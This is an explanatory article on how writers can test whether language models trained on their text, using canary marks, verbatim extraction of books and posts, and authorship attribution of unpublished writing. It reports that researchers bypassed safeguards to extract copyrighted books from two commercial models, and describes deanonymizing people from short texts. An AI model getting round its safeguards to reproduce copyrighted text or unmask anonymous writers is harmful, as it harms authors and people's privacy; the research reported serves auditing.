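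The researchers fine-tuned two open models, each with about 7 billion weights, for three passes over 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, of which 40 or 60 carried the mark. The test detected 29 of the 30 marks. It never detected an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts. Using 99 unused marks for comparison limits the false positive rate to at most 1%. With only a few marked documents, the models almost never reproduced the reply. On blog posts, the reproduction rate rose sharply at about 40 marked documents for one model and 60 for the other.

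The marks also survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including those for C4 and the Pile, but a developer who strips invisible characters would remove all the marks. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works for pretraining, where the marked posts would be a tiny share of the data.

Huang and colleagues mark documents by drawing 250 pairs of common words at random and editing the text so that the two words of a pair occur together more often. After fine-tuning, they have the model write 20,000 short texts and check whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other pairs do. As before, the false positive rate is limited because a model that hasn't trained on the documents contains no information about which pairs were drawn. The test succeeded in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false positive rate. The marked text came from sets of exam questions. When it made up only 0.7%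 of the fine-tuning data, the test worked on the two larger models but failed on the two smaller ones.

Cui and colleagues came closest to reproducing pretraining. They took OLMo-7B, already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and continued training it on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. After further training on question answering, the model gave the right details about the pie 76.5% of the time. But the pie documents made up about half a percent of the added text and came near the end of training. These conditions are far more favourable than a blogger could arrange.

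These experiments show that a tester can detect a mark in fine-tuning data without word probabilities, but none shows this for a mark scattered through a full pretraining run. To test for such a mark, Ilse would need a model with open weights, or an arbiter, such as one a court appoints, with access to the company's probabilities.

### What a mark can tell Ilse

Writers can't add a mark to copies of their work that companies have already collected. If Ilse adds her number to ten-year-old posts today, copies collected last year still won't contain it. A positive result would show only that a developer used a version from after the change.

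If she finds the mark, the bound justifies a strong conclusion that the model trained on text containing her number, but she can't tell which page it came from. Putting the same number on every post makes it easier to detect, but she can't tell whether the company used all 300 posts or half of them. Giving each post its own number would show her, but a single copy of each would be almost impossible to detect. The text may also have reached the model through a copy of her site or a chat into which someone pasted the page code. Anyone who reads that code could copy the number into other documents, so she shouldn't advertise it. If she tests a chat product, she has to switch off web search.

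A missing mark is much weaker evidence. The hobby site that copied her best-known post probably took only the visible words, so a model could train on every sentence of that copy without training on the number. A cleaning filter may have deleted it from her own pages, or the crawler may have visited before she added it. Even if all 300 copies reached the training data, the model may not have retained enough for the test to detect. The researchers in these experiments put the marks into the training data themselves, so their detection rates don't account for the chance that a mark is lost before training.

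## Recovering a person's text word for word

A canary can't help with posts that a company collected before the writer marked them. For those posts, the best evidence is a model reproducing the text. If Ilse gives a model the first line of an old post and gets back the next three sentences exactly as she wrote them, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Researchers call this extraction. It depends on memorisation, which means that the weights hold enough information about a text for the model to give it an unusually high probability.

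### Why a long match is stronger than a low loss

To reproduce a particular 50-token passage (about 37 words) once in every thousand attempts, a model must give each token a probability of about 87% on average, which is a loss of 0.14 per token. Ordinary prose that the model hasn't memorised often has a loss of 2 or 3 per token. At a loss of 2.1, the chance of producing the same passage is less than one in 10⁴⁵.

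Membership tests rely on much smaller differences. In the OLMo experiment, adding a paper to the training data lowered the model's loss on that paper by 0.023 per token, which makes a 50-token stretch about three times as likely. A model's familiarity with the subject can easily have an effect of that size, but it can't make an unusual passage 10⁴² times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership tests as proof, accept extraction for this reason. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts the tester tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible continuations. If a model that never trained on the text would find all those continuations about equally likely, then

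$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so a correct one doesn't show that the model was trained on a particular text. By contrast, the first twenty or so words of a New York Times report about Russian bounties in Afghanistan could continue in many ways, but ChatGPT continued them as the newspaper had.

If one of Ilse's sentences left only two plausible choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations. Even after a thousand different prompts, the chance of a model producing her exact words by luck would be at most about one in 10¹². This is only a rough guide because real continuations aren't equally likely, but it shows why researchers want short prompts and long, unusual output.

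### Ruling out other explanations

The simplest alternative is **web search**, so Ilse has to switch it off, along with any memory of earlier chats.

**Text in the prompt** can also produce a match, because any capable model will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not it trained on that sentence. Cooper (2026) describes a subtler case in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, an earlier paper, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers had given the models detailed summaries of each excerpt, asked for the full passage 100 times, and counted every run of five matching words found anywhere in the book.

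Cooper objects that a match such as "two cups on the table" could occur by chance or come from the summary, and that the paper has no control experiments to show how often that happens. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens. He accepts that the paper also found genuine matches hundreds of words long. He published his objections after people planning lawsuits told him they wanted to cite the paper.

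A carefully chosen prompt can also make a model output text it wasn't trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used a program to search for prompts that made an open model, Llama 2 13B, output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method got the model to output a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained.

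They also measured how often **stock phrases** produce a match. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and another 5,000 from articles written after its cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether its most probable continuation was exactly right:

| Length of match | Passages in the training data | False positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
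| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

By these figures, a 10-token match multiplies the odds that the model trained on the passage by about 4, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. A 50-token match multiplies them by about 18, which raises 50% to 95%. The factor of 18 is too low, because the 0.04% comes from a single later passage whose text turned out to be in the training data. The factor of 4 is probably too high, since articles about new events are harder to predict.

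The last alternative is that the model learned the text from **quotation by other people**. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They still extracted a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Ilse should therefore leave out her joke about bellows and choose a passage that nobody has quoted.

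### Books from downloadable models

The same study examined 200 books and 14 models with open weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Starting every ten characters through a book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This table gives the share of two novels that each model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts:

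| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The training data for all three models included Books3, which contains both novels. Someone who tried to extract *Sandman Slim* would have recovered almost nothing and might have wrongly concluded that the models had not been trained on it.

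Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Across random passages from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6%. But it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book when the researchers gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", had it continue from its own output, and added chapter headings where it tended to stop.

Longer prompts can also recover more text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. So a writer who has tried only one short prompt has learned little about what the model memorised.

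Much of what a model memorises is too unlikely to ever turn up in a chat. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They counted a stretch of the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the newer one, leaving out quotations. The 70-billion-weight model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per stretch would extract only 12.3%. The least likely memorised stretches would take more than 10²¹ attempts.

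### Books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same thing on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

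| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of the models. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because its safeguards made it refuse to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted 10% or less of most of the other copyrighted books.

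None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. They also failed on a control, a novel published in July 2025, after all their training cutoffs. The companies may have trained on the first book and almost certainly had not trained on the second, but the test gave the same result for both.

In its attempt at *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the same characters and a similar pale figure coming out of the trees, but no passage was close enough to the original for Ahmed and colleagues to count it as extraction. Such a resemblance can mislead an author, because the model could have learned the plot from summaries and fan sites.

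### How the rate depends on copies

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how often extraction succeeds as the number of copies of a text rises. They fine-tuned two small models on emails from Enron, then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and checked whether it produced the right number:

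| Model | One copy of the email | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion weights | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

These rates are high because the fine-tuning set was tiny, at about 17,000 emails, and a phone number is short. They are more relevant to the drafts Ilse pasted into ChatGPT than to her blog, though a company's fine-tuning data would be far larger. Von Arx and Dieudonné found that even passages repeated up to 128 times in pretraining were rarely easy to reproduce.

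A model can occasionally reproduce a passage word for word when its training data contains only one copy. Al Sahili and colleagues used a benchmark of 100-token passages that each appear exactly once in the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the first half of each passage, and its best guess at the second half was exactly right about 51% of the time. But the benchmark's creators had deliberately picked passages that were fairly easy to extract, and some may have had near copies elsewhere in the data, which an exact count would miss.

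### Extraction and membership scores

A text can be hard to extract from a model even when a membership test confidently flags it as training data. Hayes and colleagues tested a model with 140 million weights. They took the 1,000 texts that their strongest test, LiRA, ranked as most likely to be members, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured the probability of the next 50. For the easiest member, they would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing those next 50 tokens once.

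The two methods measure different things. LiRA compares a text's loss with what it would have been without training on that text. If training lowered the loss on Ilse's post from 2.8 to 2.6, and the loss hardly varied between training runs, LiRA would flag the post with confidence. But the model's chance of producing 50 tokens of the post would still be less than one in 10⁵⁶. A model may also reproduce a famous quotation perfectly when LiRA can't tell whether a particular page containing it was in the training data, because removing that page would barely change the loss.

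Membership scores can still help someone who extracts text they can't check, such as a possible phone number. In the GPT-Neo experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 candidate endings for each passage and used different scores to pick the best. The most elaborate scores were correct 51.0% of the time, barely better than the 50.8% for the model's own probability.

The scores worked better for deciding which of the chosen endings to believe. The model's own probability had an AUC of 0.826. The best score, which compares an ending's probability with and without the true beginning in front of it, reached 0.879. At a cut-off that accepted 5% of wrong endings, it kept about 41% of the correct ones. Ilse has less use for this because she can compare the model's output with her own post.

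### Trying it on a blog

*Harry Potter* is easy to extract because the web has many copies of the book and many quotations from it. A forum comment usually exists once, perhaps with a copy or two on other sites. It may also be too short to test. A 60-word comment has only about 80 tokens, and the tester needs some for the prompt and 50 for the match.

Failing to recover a passage is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. OLMo reproduced 50 tokens from only 0.74% of Wikipedia passages that were certainly in its training data. If the rate for blog posts were that high, a failed attempt would lower Ilse's estimate from 50% to 49.8%. Her posts have fewer copies than Wikipedia articles, so the change should be smaller.

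She can make a success convincing by choosing the passages in advance, supplying only the opening of each, and recording every attempt. She should run the same test on posts she wrote after the model's cutoff. If she accepts 10-token matches, the Wikipedia false positive rate implies five or six chance matches among her 300 posts, even if the model trained on none of them. If she requires 50-token matches from passages that nobody quotes, she should expect no chance matches.

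A match that long would be strong evidence that her words were in the training data, though they could have come from the hobby site's copy.

### Reproduced text in court

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most are about training, but a growing number are about output.

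On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that those replies infringed copyright and that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in 2025, holding that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images.

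The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI, using ChatGPT's continuations of its articles as evidence. In 2025 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss the claim that the models' output was substantially similar to the newspaper's work, but it did not decide whether the claim was correct. The same court later allowed similar claims by other plaintiffs against OpenAI to proceed.

Two other American rulings that year went against authors on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic later settled, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges held that training could be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Both noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of the models reproducing their books. Coates, a plaintiff in the Meta case, might have had stronger evidence, because Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 31%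 of his book.

American developers in the training cases generally concede that their data contained the works and argue that the copying was fair use. So the plaintiffs need reproduced text to show that the output infringes or that the model contains a copy, not to prove training.

No American court had decided the second point when Lemley and Cooper wrote. They expect courts to find a copy in a model only if people can extract the work without much difficulty. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Anthropic and Meta.) Cooper, Lemley and colleagues add that the case for holding a developer liable is weaker when a user runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing reply. If Ilse got a paragraph of her reed-tuning post on the five-hundredth attempt, it would still be good evidence that the model was trained on her words, but it might not help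 her much in an American court.

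## Asking a model who wrote a new text

Extraction tests an old post that may be in the training data. In 2026, many writers instead tested a passage they had never published, which can't be in that data. They pasted it into a chatbot with web search and memory switched off and asked who wrote it. If nothing in the conversation reveals the writer's name, a model can answer correctly only by luck or because training on other texts connected that name with something in the passage. Researchers call this task authorship attribution.

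### Kelsey Piper's drafts

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written online for her whole adult life, has a private set of tests for new models, one of which is to give them her unpublished writing and ask who wrote it. Models usually gave "flattering wrong answers", according to a post of 17 April 2026 quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026), but that day Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 named her.

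Kelsey Piper gave chatbots 125 words of a draft political column and asked who wrote it, as she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude named her, ChatGPT named Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini named Scott Alexander. Yglesias and Alexander both write widely read blogs. Piper had no memory enabled and used a private chat mode. Claude also named her when a friend tried it on his own computer and when she used the programming interface.

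Few people write political columns, so the subject already left fewer possible authors. But Claude also named her as the author of a pupil's progress report, a film review (a genre she had never published in), part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. Claude needed about 500 words of the novel to identify her. The essay described competitive debating, which may have been a clue.

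FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, on a similar test she ran. Claude named her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. It needed fewer words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details.

The reasons the models gave Piper were often nonsense. Claude justified its answer on the film review by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement she has links to, famously love the film. She thinks the models make up these explanations afterwards, so a convincing explanation isn't evidence of how a model reached the name.

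Claude's failures in her tests are at least as informative. It couldn't identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. When she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend. Piper attributes these errors to people picking up habits of style from their circle. Claude may also default to the best-known names in a circle. Either way, it can name Piper for text she didn't write, so a correct answer on her own text is weaker evidence than it seems.

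### Writers with smaller audiences

Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities. Opus 4.7 reliably named him from a passage describing a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he thought he had published at most three passing comments. But his prompt helped by telling the model that it had consistently identified him before from two or three paragraphs. This implies a writer whom the model can identify and who runs this sort of experiment. Stevens couldn't get his name from the prompt alone, but the prompt and passage together may reveal more than either does separately.

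Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who posts on LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI), repeated each test many times in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. "Truesight" is slang for a model's ability to identify who wrote a text. He gave the model two short messages he had sent to friends, one of which mentioned a list of Finns. In 30 runs, the model named him 12 times, got his first name wrong once, and named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish LessWrong writer, 17 times. A single run could therefore have given either name.

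Longer passages gave steadier results, and Järviniemi tried to find out which clues the model was using. He shortened a 500-word English text from the end until the model stopped naming him. Removing one slightly awkward sentence, about being anxious that other people would dismiss something, reduced the successes from 6 in 12 runs to none, which suggests that wording mattered as well as subject. A reader tried a version of the test on his own messages, and the model never named Järviniemi in ten runs. When the reader changed a reference to Estonia into one to Finland, the model named Järviniemi in five of ten, so a single biographical clue can also change the answer.

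Järviniemi's most useful control was a text with almost no content, one sentence about a discussion with his mother. When the model named anyone, its most common answer was Scott Alexander. If Alexander tested his own writing without that control, he might mistake the model's default answer for recognition.

These reports also can't show how often the test works, because writers are more likely to publish the result when the model names them than when it names a stranger.

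### An experiment on 18,677 texts

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could identify a text's author. Each model received one text and a prompt asking for the author's name, or the username for Reddit comments. The prompt asked for a best answer even if the model was unsure, the clues it relied on, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

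Some of the texts were private. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities became public. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had access as a programme co-chair, and he ran those experiments himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own reviews for other conferences.

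The remaining texts were public but new. Desai and colleagues collected journal reviews, papers about language processing, short stories and Reddit comments that appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They removed bylines and other direct identifiers but left in references to the writer's own work. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is June 2026. These are the shares of texts for which each model gave the right name:

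| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Six researchers' own reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
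| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

The ICML figures count answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls from 55.5% to 50.2%, which is still high given that the author could be anyone.

The models scored low on journal reviews because of the 770 reviews, out of 1,559, that a commercial detector classified as AI-generated. They named the supposed author of only 1–4% of those, while Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the rest. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

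### Confidence and repeated runs

A model's stated confidence is informative, but only for some models. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. The published totals imply that only about 7% of its other answers were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weights model, gave a confidence of at least 25% for most of its answers, and only 7% of those were correct.

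Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Its overall score stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Of the 1,240 comments for which it gave a valid answer in every run, it was right all five times on 25%, wrong all five times on 63%, and right in only some runs on 12%.

An answer that stays the same across runs can still be wrong. The model gave the same username in all five runs for 404 comments, but 94 of those answers, nearly a quarter, were wrong. A writer who repeats the test can therefore rule out a lucky guess in a single run, but not a tendency to give a particular name.

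### Subject or style

The models may simply know who works on which topics. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers that the detector classified as human-written. In two versions of the test, the model saw only a description of the paper and named two researchers who work on the problem, one junior and one senior. In the third, it saw the main text and named the most likely junior and senior authors.

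| What the model received | Papers for which it named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords on the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

The topic alone was rarely enough. But the rise from 12% to 76% doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the full text also contains the detailed argument and the authors' citations of their own work. Fable 5.2 named a co-author for 72% of papers that cited the authors' own work and 42% of those that didn't. For journal reviews, the figures were 80% and 17%.

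Two other results help separate style from subject. Given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time, compared with 28% when it had the review. When Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite the six researchers' reviews to keep the meaning but make the style less identifiable, Opus 5.5's score dropped from 41% to about 16%. The same treatment reduced its score on papers only from 35% to 31%. So much of the evidence of who wrote a review seems to be in its wording, while for a paper it seems to be mostly in the content.

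### Exposure and familiarity

Exposure means how much text by or about a person a model met in training. Nobody outside the companies can measure it for these models, so Desai and colleagues used stand-ins. On Reddit, they counted each account's posts and comments over a year in the subreddit (topic forum) that the test comment came from:

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
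|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Stories showed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and for every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

A model could produce part of the Reddit pattern without recognising anybody's writing. If it always named the most active member of a subreddit, it would be right only about that member's comments. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.2's confident answers on the public texts were nearly always right, and even a model that guessed this way would have to learn from its training data who the most active member was.

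Asking the model how well it knows a name turned out to predict success better than counting posts. In separate conversations, Desai and colleagues gave the model only the name or username and had it rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. As a way of separating the Reddit accounts that Opus 5.5 could identify from those it couldn't, the rating had an AUC of 0.89, against 0.78 for posting activity. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 named between 17% and 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the others. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. (Opus 5.5 could also imitate some of the Reddit users it recognised.)

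The most direct evidence of a link to training data is weaker. Desai and colleagues counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success at identifying that reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations. Dolma isn't Anthropic's training data, so a loose relationship is about the most one could expect.

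All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody has retrained one of these models without a particular writer's text to see whether it still names the writer. Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings also predicted the successes of Gemini, another company's model, and Gemini's ratings predicted Opus 5.5's successes. This suggests that the ratings largely reflect how visible a person is on the web, so a high rating from one model is weak evidence of what its company collected.

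### What a correct name shows

Suppose a model names Ilse Brandt as the author of an unpublished piece, and she has ruled out lucky guesses and leaks from the conversation. The model must have learned something in training that connects her name with the piece's subject or style. This finding is stronger than anything the loss tests could tell her about a single post, but it only shows that the model learned something about her, and she wanted to know whether it was trained on particular texts.

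In the ICML experiment, models identified thousands of reviewers although the reviews had never been public. They must have relied on other text, such as the reviewers' papers, many of them written with co-authors, or pages that mention their work. So a model can identify a reviewer correctly without having trained on that person's reviews, and it could likewise recognize Ilse's writing without having trained on Ilse's blog.

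If the piece is about reed tuning, the newspaper profile of her might be enough for the model to name her. Few people write about accordion repair, so a model that learned her name and trade from the profile could name her for any competent piece on the subject. If the model names her for a piece about baking bread that doesn't mention her town or her work, the profile is a much less likely source, because it contains little of her prose. The model probably learned to connect her name with her way of writing from text she wrote, though that could still be the hobby site's copy, if it credited her, or long quotations elsewhere.

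For the same reason, a model that gives a Reddit user's correct username provides better evidence that it trained on the person's own writing than one that correctly names a famous writer. Most usernames appear mainly beside the user's own comments, whereas journalists and critics write a lot about well-known novelists. But no version of the test can show which comments the model trained on, who collected them or whether the person had opted out.

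### Why a miss shows little

A model's failure to name the author of a new text is weak evidence that it didn't train on their writing, unless they are very prolific. Fable 5.2 failed to name the author of 87% of comments by Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts in the year. If it trained on all of those users' comments, and can't name anyone whose writing it didn't train on, a failure would lower such a user's estimate that it trained on their writing from 50% to 47%. For users with more than 500 posts, a failure would lower the estimate to 24%.

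A model may also not name a writer it could identify. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to his first post, Stevens reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused far more often than Opus 4.7 and never named him. A commenter needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would guess who wrote his article, and his name wasn't among its first twenty guesses. Opus 4.7 had succeeded with the same prompt. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the newer model to avoid such answers, while another thought it was less capable. Under either explanation, Stevens's writing could still be in the pretraining data.

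The wording of the question and the tool used to ask it also affect how many writers a model names correctly. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 in three ways on the same 500 Reddit comments, a sample with more familiar users than usual. Their detailed prompt, sent through the programming interface, got 181 correct names, and a plain question about which user wrote the comment got 157. The same plain question through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got 22, because the model mostly declined to answer, usually citing the harm of naming the wrong person.

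The amount of reasoning matters most for people who are only slightly familiar to the model. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, its score rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, while for very familiar accounts it stayed near 90%. A blogger like Ilse, who may be barely familiar to a model, should use the highest setting.

### A self-test with controls

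As with extraction, web search has to be off, because a model can identify a writer through search alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave a model web search and summaries of 338 Hacker News users' activity, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

Account settings can also influence the model's guess. A reader of The Argument tried Piper's test and kept getting the names of writers listed in his own saved preferences. After he deleted the preferences, the model consistently answered "Kelsey Piper". The safest way to run the test is through the programming interface, with no added instructions. The next best is a friend's account, as long as the friend doesn't share the writer's specialty.

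Ilse could run the test like this:

1. She collects ten passages of her own, each of 500 words or more, that she wrote without AI help and has never published or pasted into a chatbot. Five are about accordions and five are about other things. She removes names, places and references to her posts.
2. For each one she finds a passage by somebody else, of similar length and on the same subject, that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. She also includes a text with almost no content, like Järviniemi's sentence.
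3. She uses one neutral prompt for everything. It doesn't say that she wrote the text or that the model has succeeded before. It asks for a name even if the model is unsure, and for a confidence.
4. She runs every passage ten times, each in a new conversation, and counts a passage as a hit if the model gives her full name in more than half of the runs. She decides on this rule, and on the model, before she starts.
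5. Afterwards, in new conversations, she asks how familiar the model is with her name, mixed in with the names of other repairers and some invented ones.

Running one passage ten times shows whether the model's answer is stable, but it counts as only one passage. Suppose the model names the writer for seven of her ten passages and for none of ten passages by other people. If its answers were unrelated to who wrote the passages, the chance that all seven would be hers is about one in 650. If it named her for only three of her passages and none of the others, the chance would be about one in ten, so she should collect more passages before concluding anything.

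The pattern of hits matters as much as the number:

| Passages for which the model names Ilse | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Accordion passages, hers and other people's | Her name is a default answer for the subject, which the model could have learned from text about her |
| Only her own accordion passages | The model connects her name with particular details or wording |
| Her passages on other subjects too | The model connects her name with her way of writing, probably from her own prose |
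| None | Almost no information, unless she has published a great deal |

Even the first pattern, which looks like a failed test, is evidence that the model's training data included her name. The controls show whether the model learned anything about how she writes.

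## Writers who recognise themselves in a model's output

A writer can come to believe, without running any test, that a model learned from her work. Ilse Brandt asks ChatGPT how to quiet a rattling bass button, and the reply has short sentences like hers, compares reeds to vocal cords as she often does, and ends with a dry remark. It feels to her like her own writing. Training on her blog could explain the resemblance, but so could several other things.

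### A Kenyan writer and ChatGPT

Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, describes in a Substack essay how he worked for days on a proposal and was then asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang accepts that there is a resemblance, as he and ChatGPT both favour balanced sentences, linking phrases and the occasional dash or semicolon. But he thinks his critics have the explanation backwards, and that ChatGPT "writes like me", or more accurately like millions of people schooled as he was.

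The schooling Olang means centred on the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam that helped to decide who got into a good secondary school. Teachers spent years preparing pupils for its forty-minute English composition paper. They taught pupils to open with a proverb or a strong statement, to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", to build each paragraph around a topic sentence and to return to the proverb at the end. Olang traces this style to the formal English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters. He argues that language models sound like a pupil who got an A because they train on a great deal of similar prose in books, academic papers, encyclopaedias and legal documents.

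Olang never claims that a company trained a model on his own work, and his argument doesn't depend on it. If he is right, a Kenyan who passed the exam and never put a word online would find the same likeness in ChatGPT's replies as a Kenyan journalist with a thousand articles in the training data, so neither could tell from the likeness whether a model was trained on their writing.

Olang argues from experience and doesn't measure how close the two styles are. He also objects to AI detectors, which he says penalise predictable wording and sentences of similar length, the qualities his teachers rewarded. The best detectors have become much more accurate. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English texts written by people, and found that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 labelled none as AI prose and Gemini 4 Carbon labelled one. That suggests software can still distinguish formal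 human prose from a model's. But these results combine many kinds of writer, so they don't show whether the detectors are fair to people schooled like Olang.

### Habits that appear whoever is asking

ChatGPT has a recognisable style of its own. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 100 texts by people, half college essays and half Wikipedia entries, with 200 texts on the same topics by ChatGPT-3.5. They counted uses of 27 very common words, such as "the", "not" and "from", whose frequency depends more on a writer's grammar than on the topic.

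The human essays differed clearly from the human Wikipedia entries. On the main measure, ChatGPT's essays and entries were statistically indistinguishable with one of the researchers' two prompts. With the other prompt they differed, though less than the human texts did. ChatGPT used more nouns than people did, put more adjectives before them and joined more phrases with "and". It used fewer past-tense verbs, adverbs and pronouns. With the first prompt, even its essays were closer to the human Wikipedia entries than to the human essays, which fits Olang's idea that the model's default is formal reference prose.

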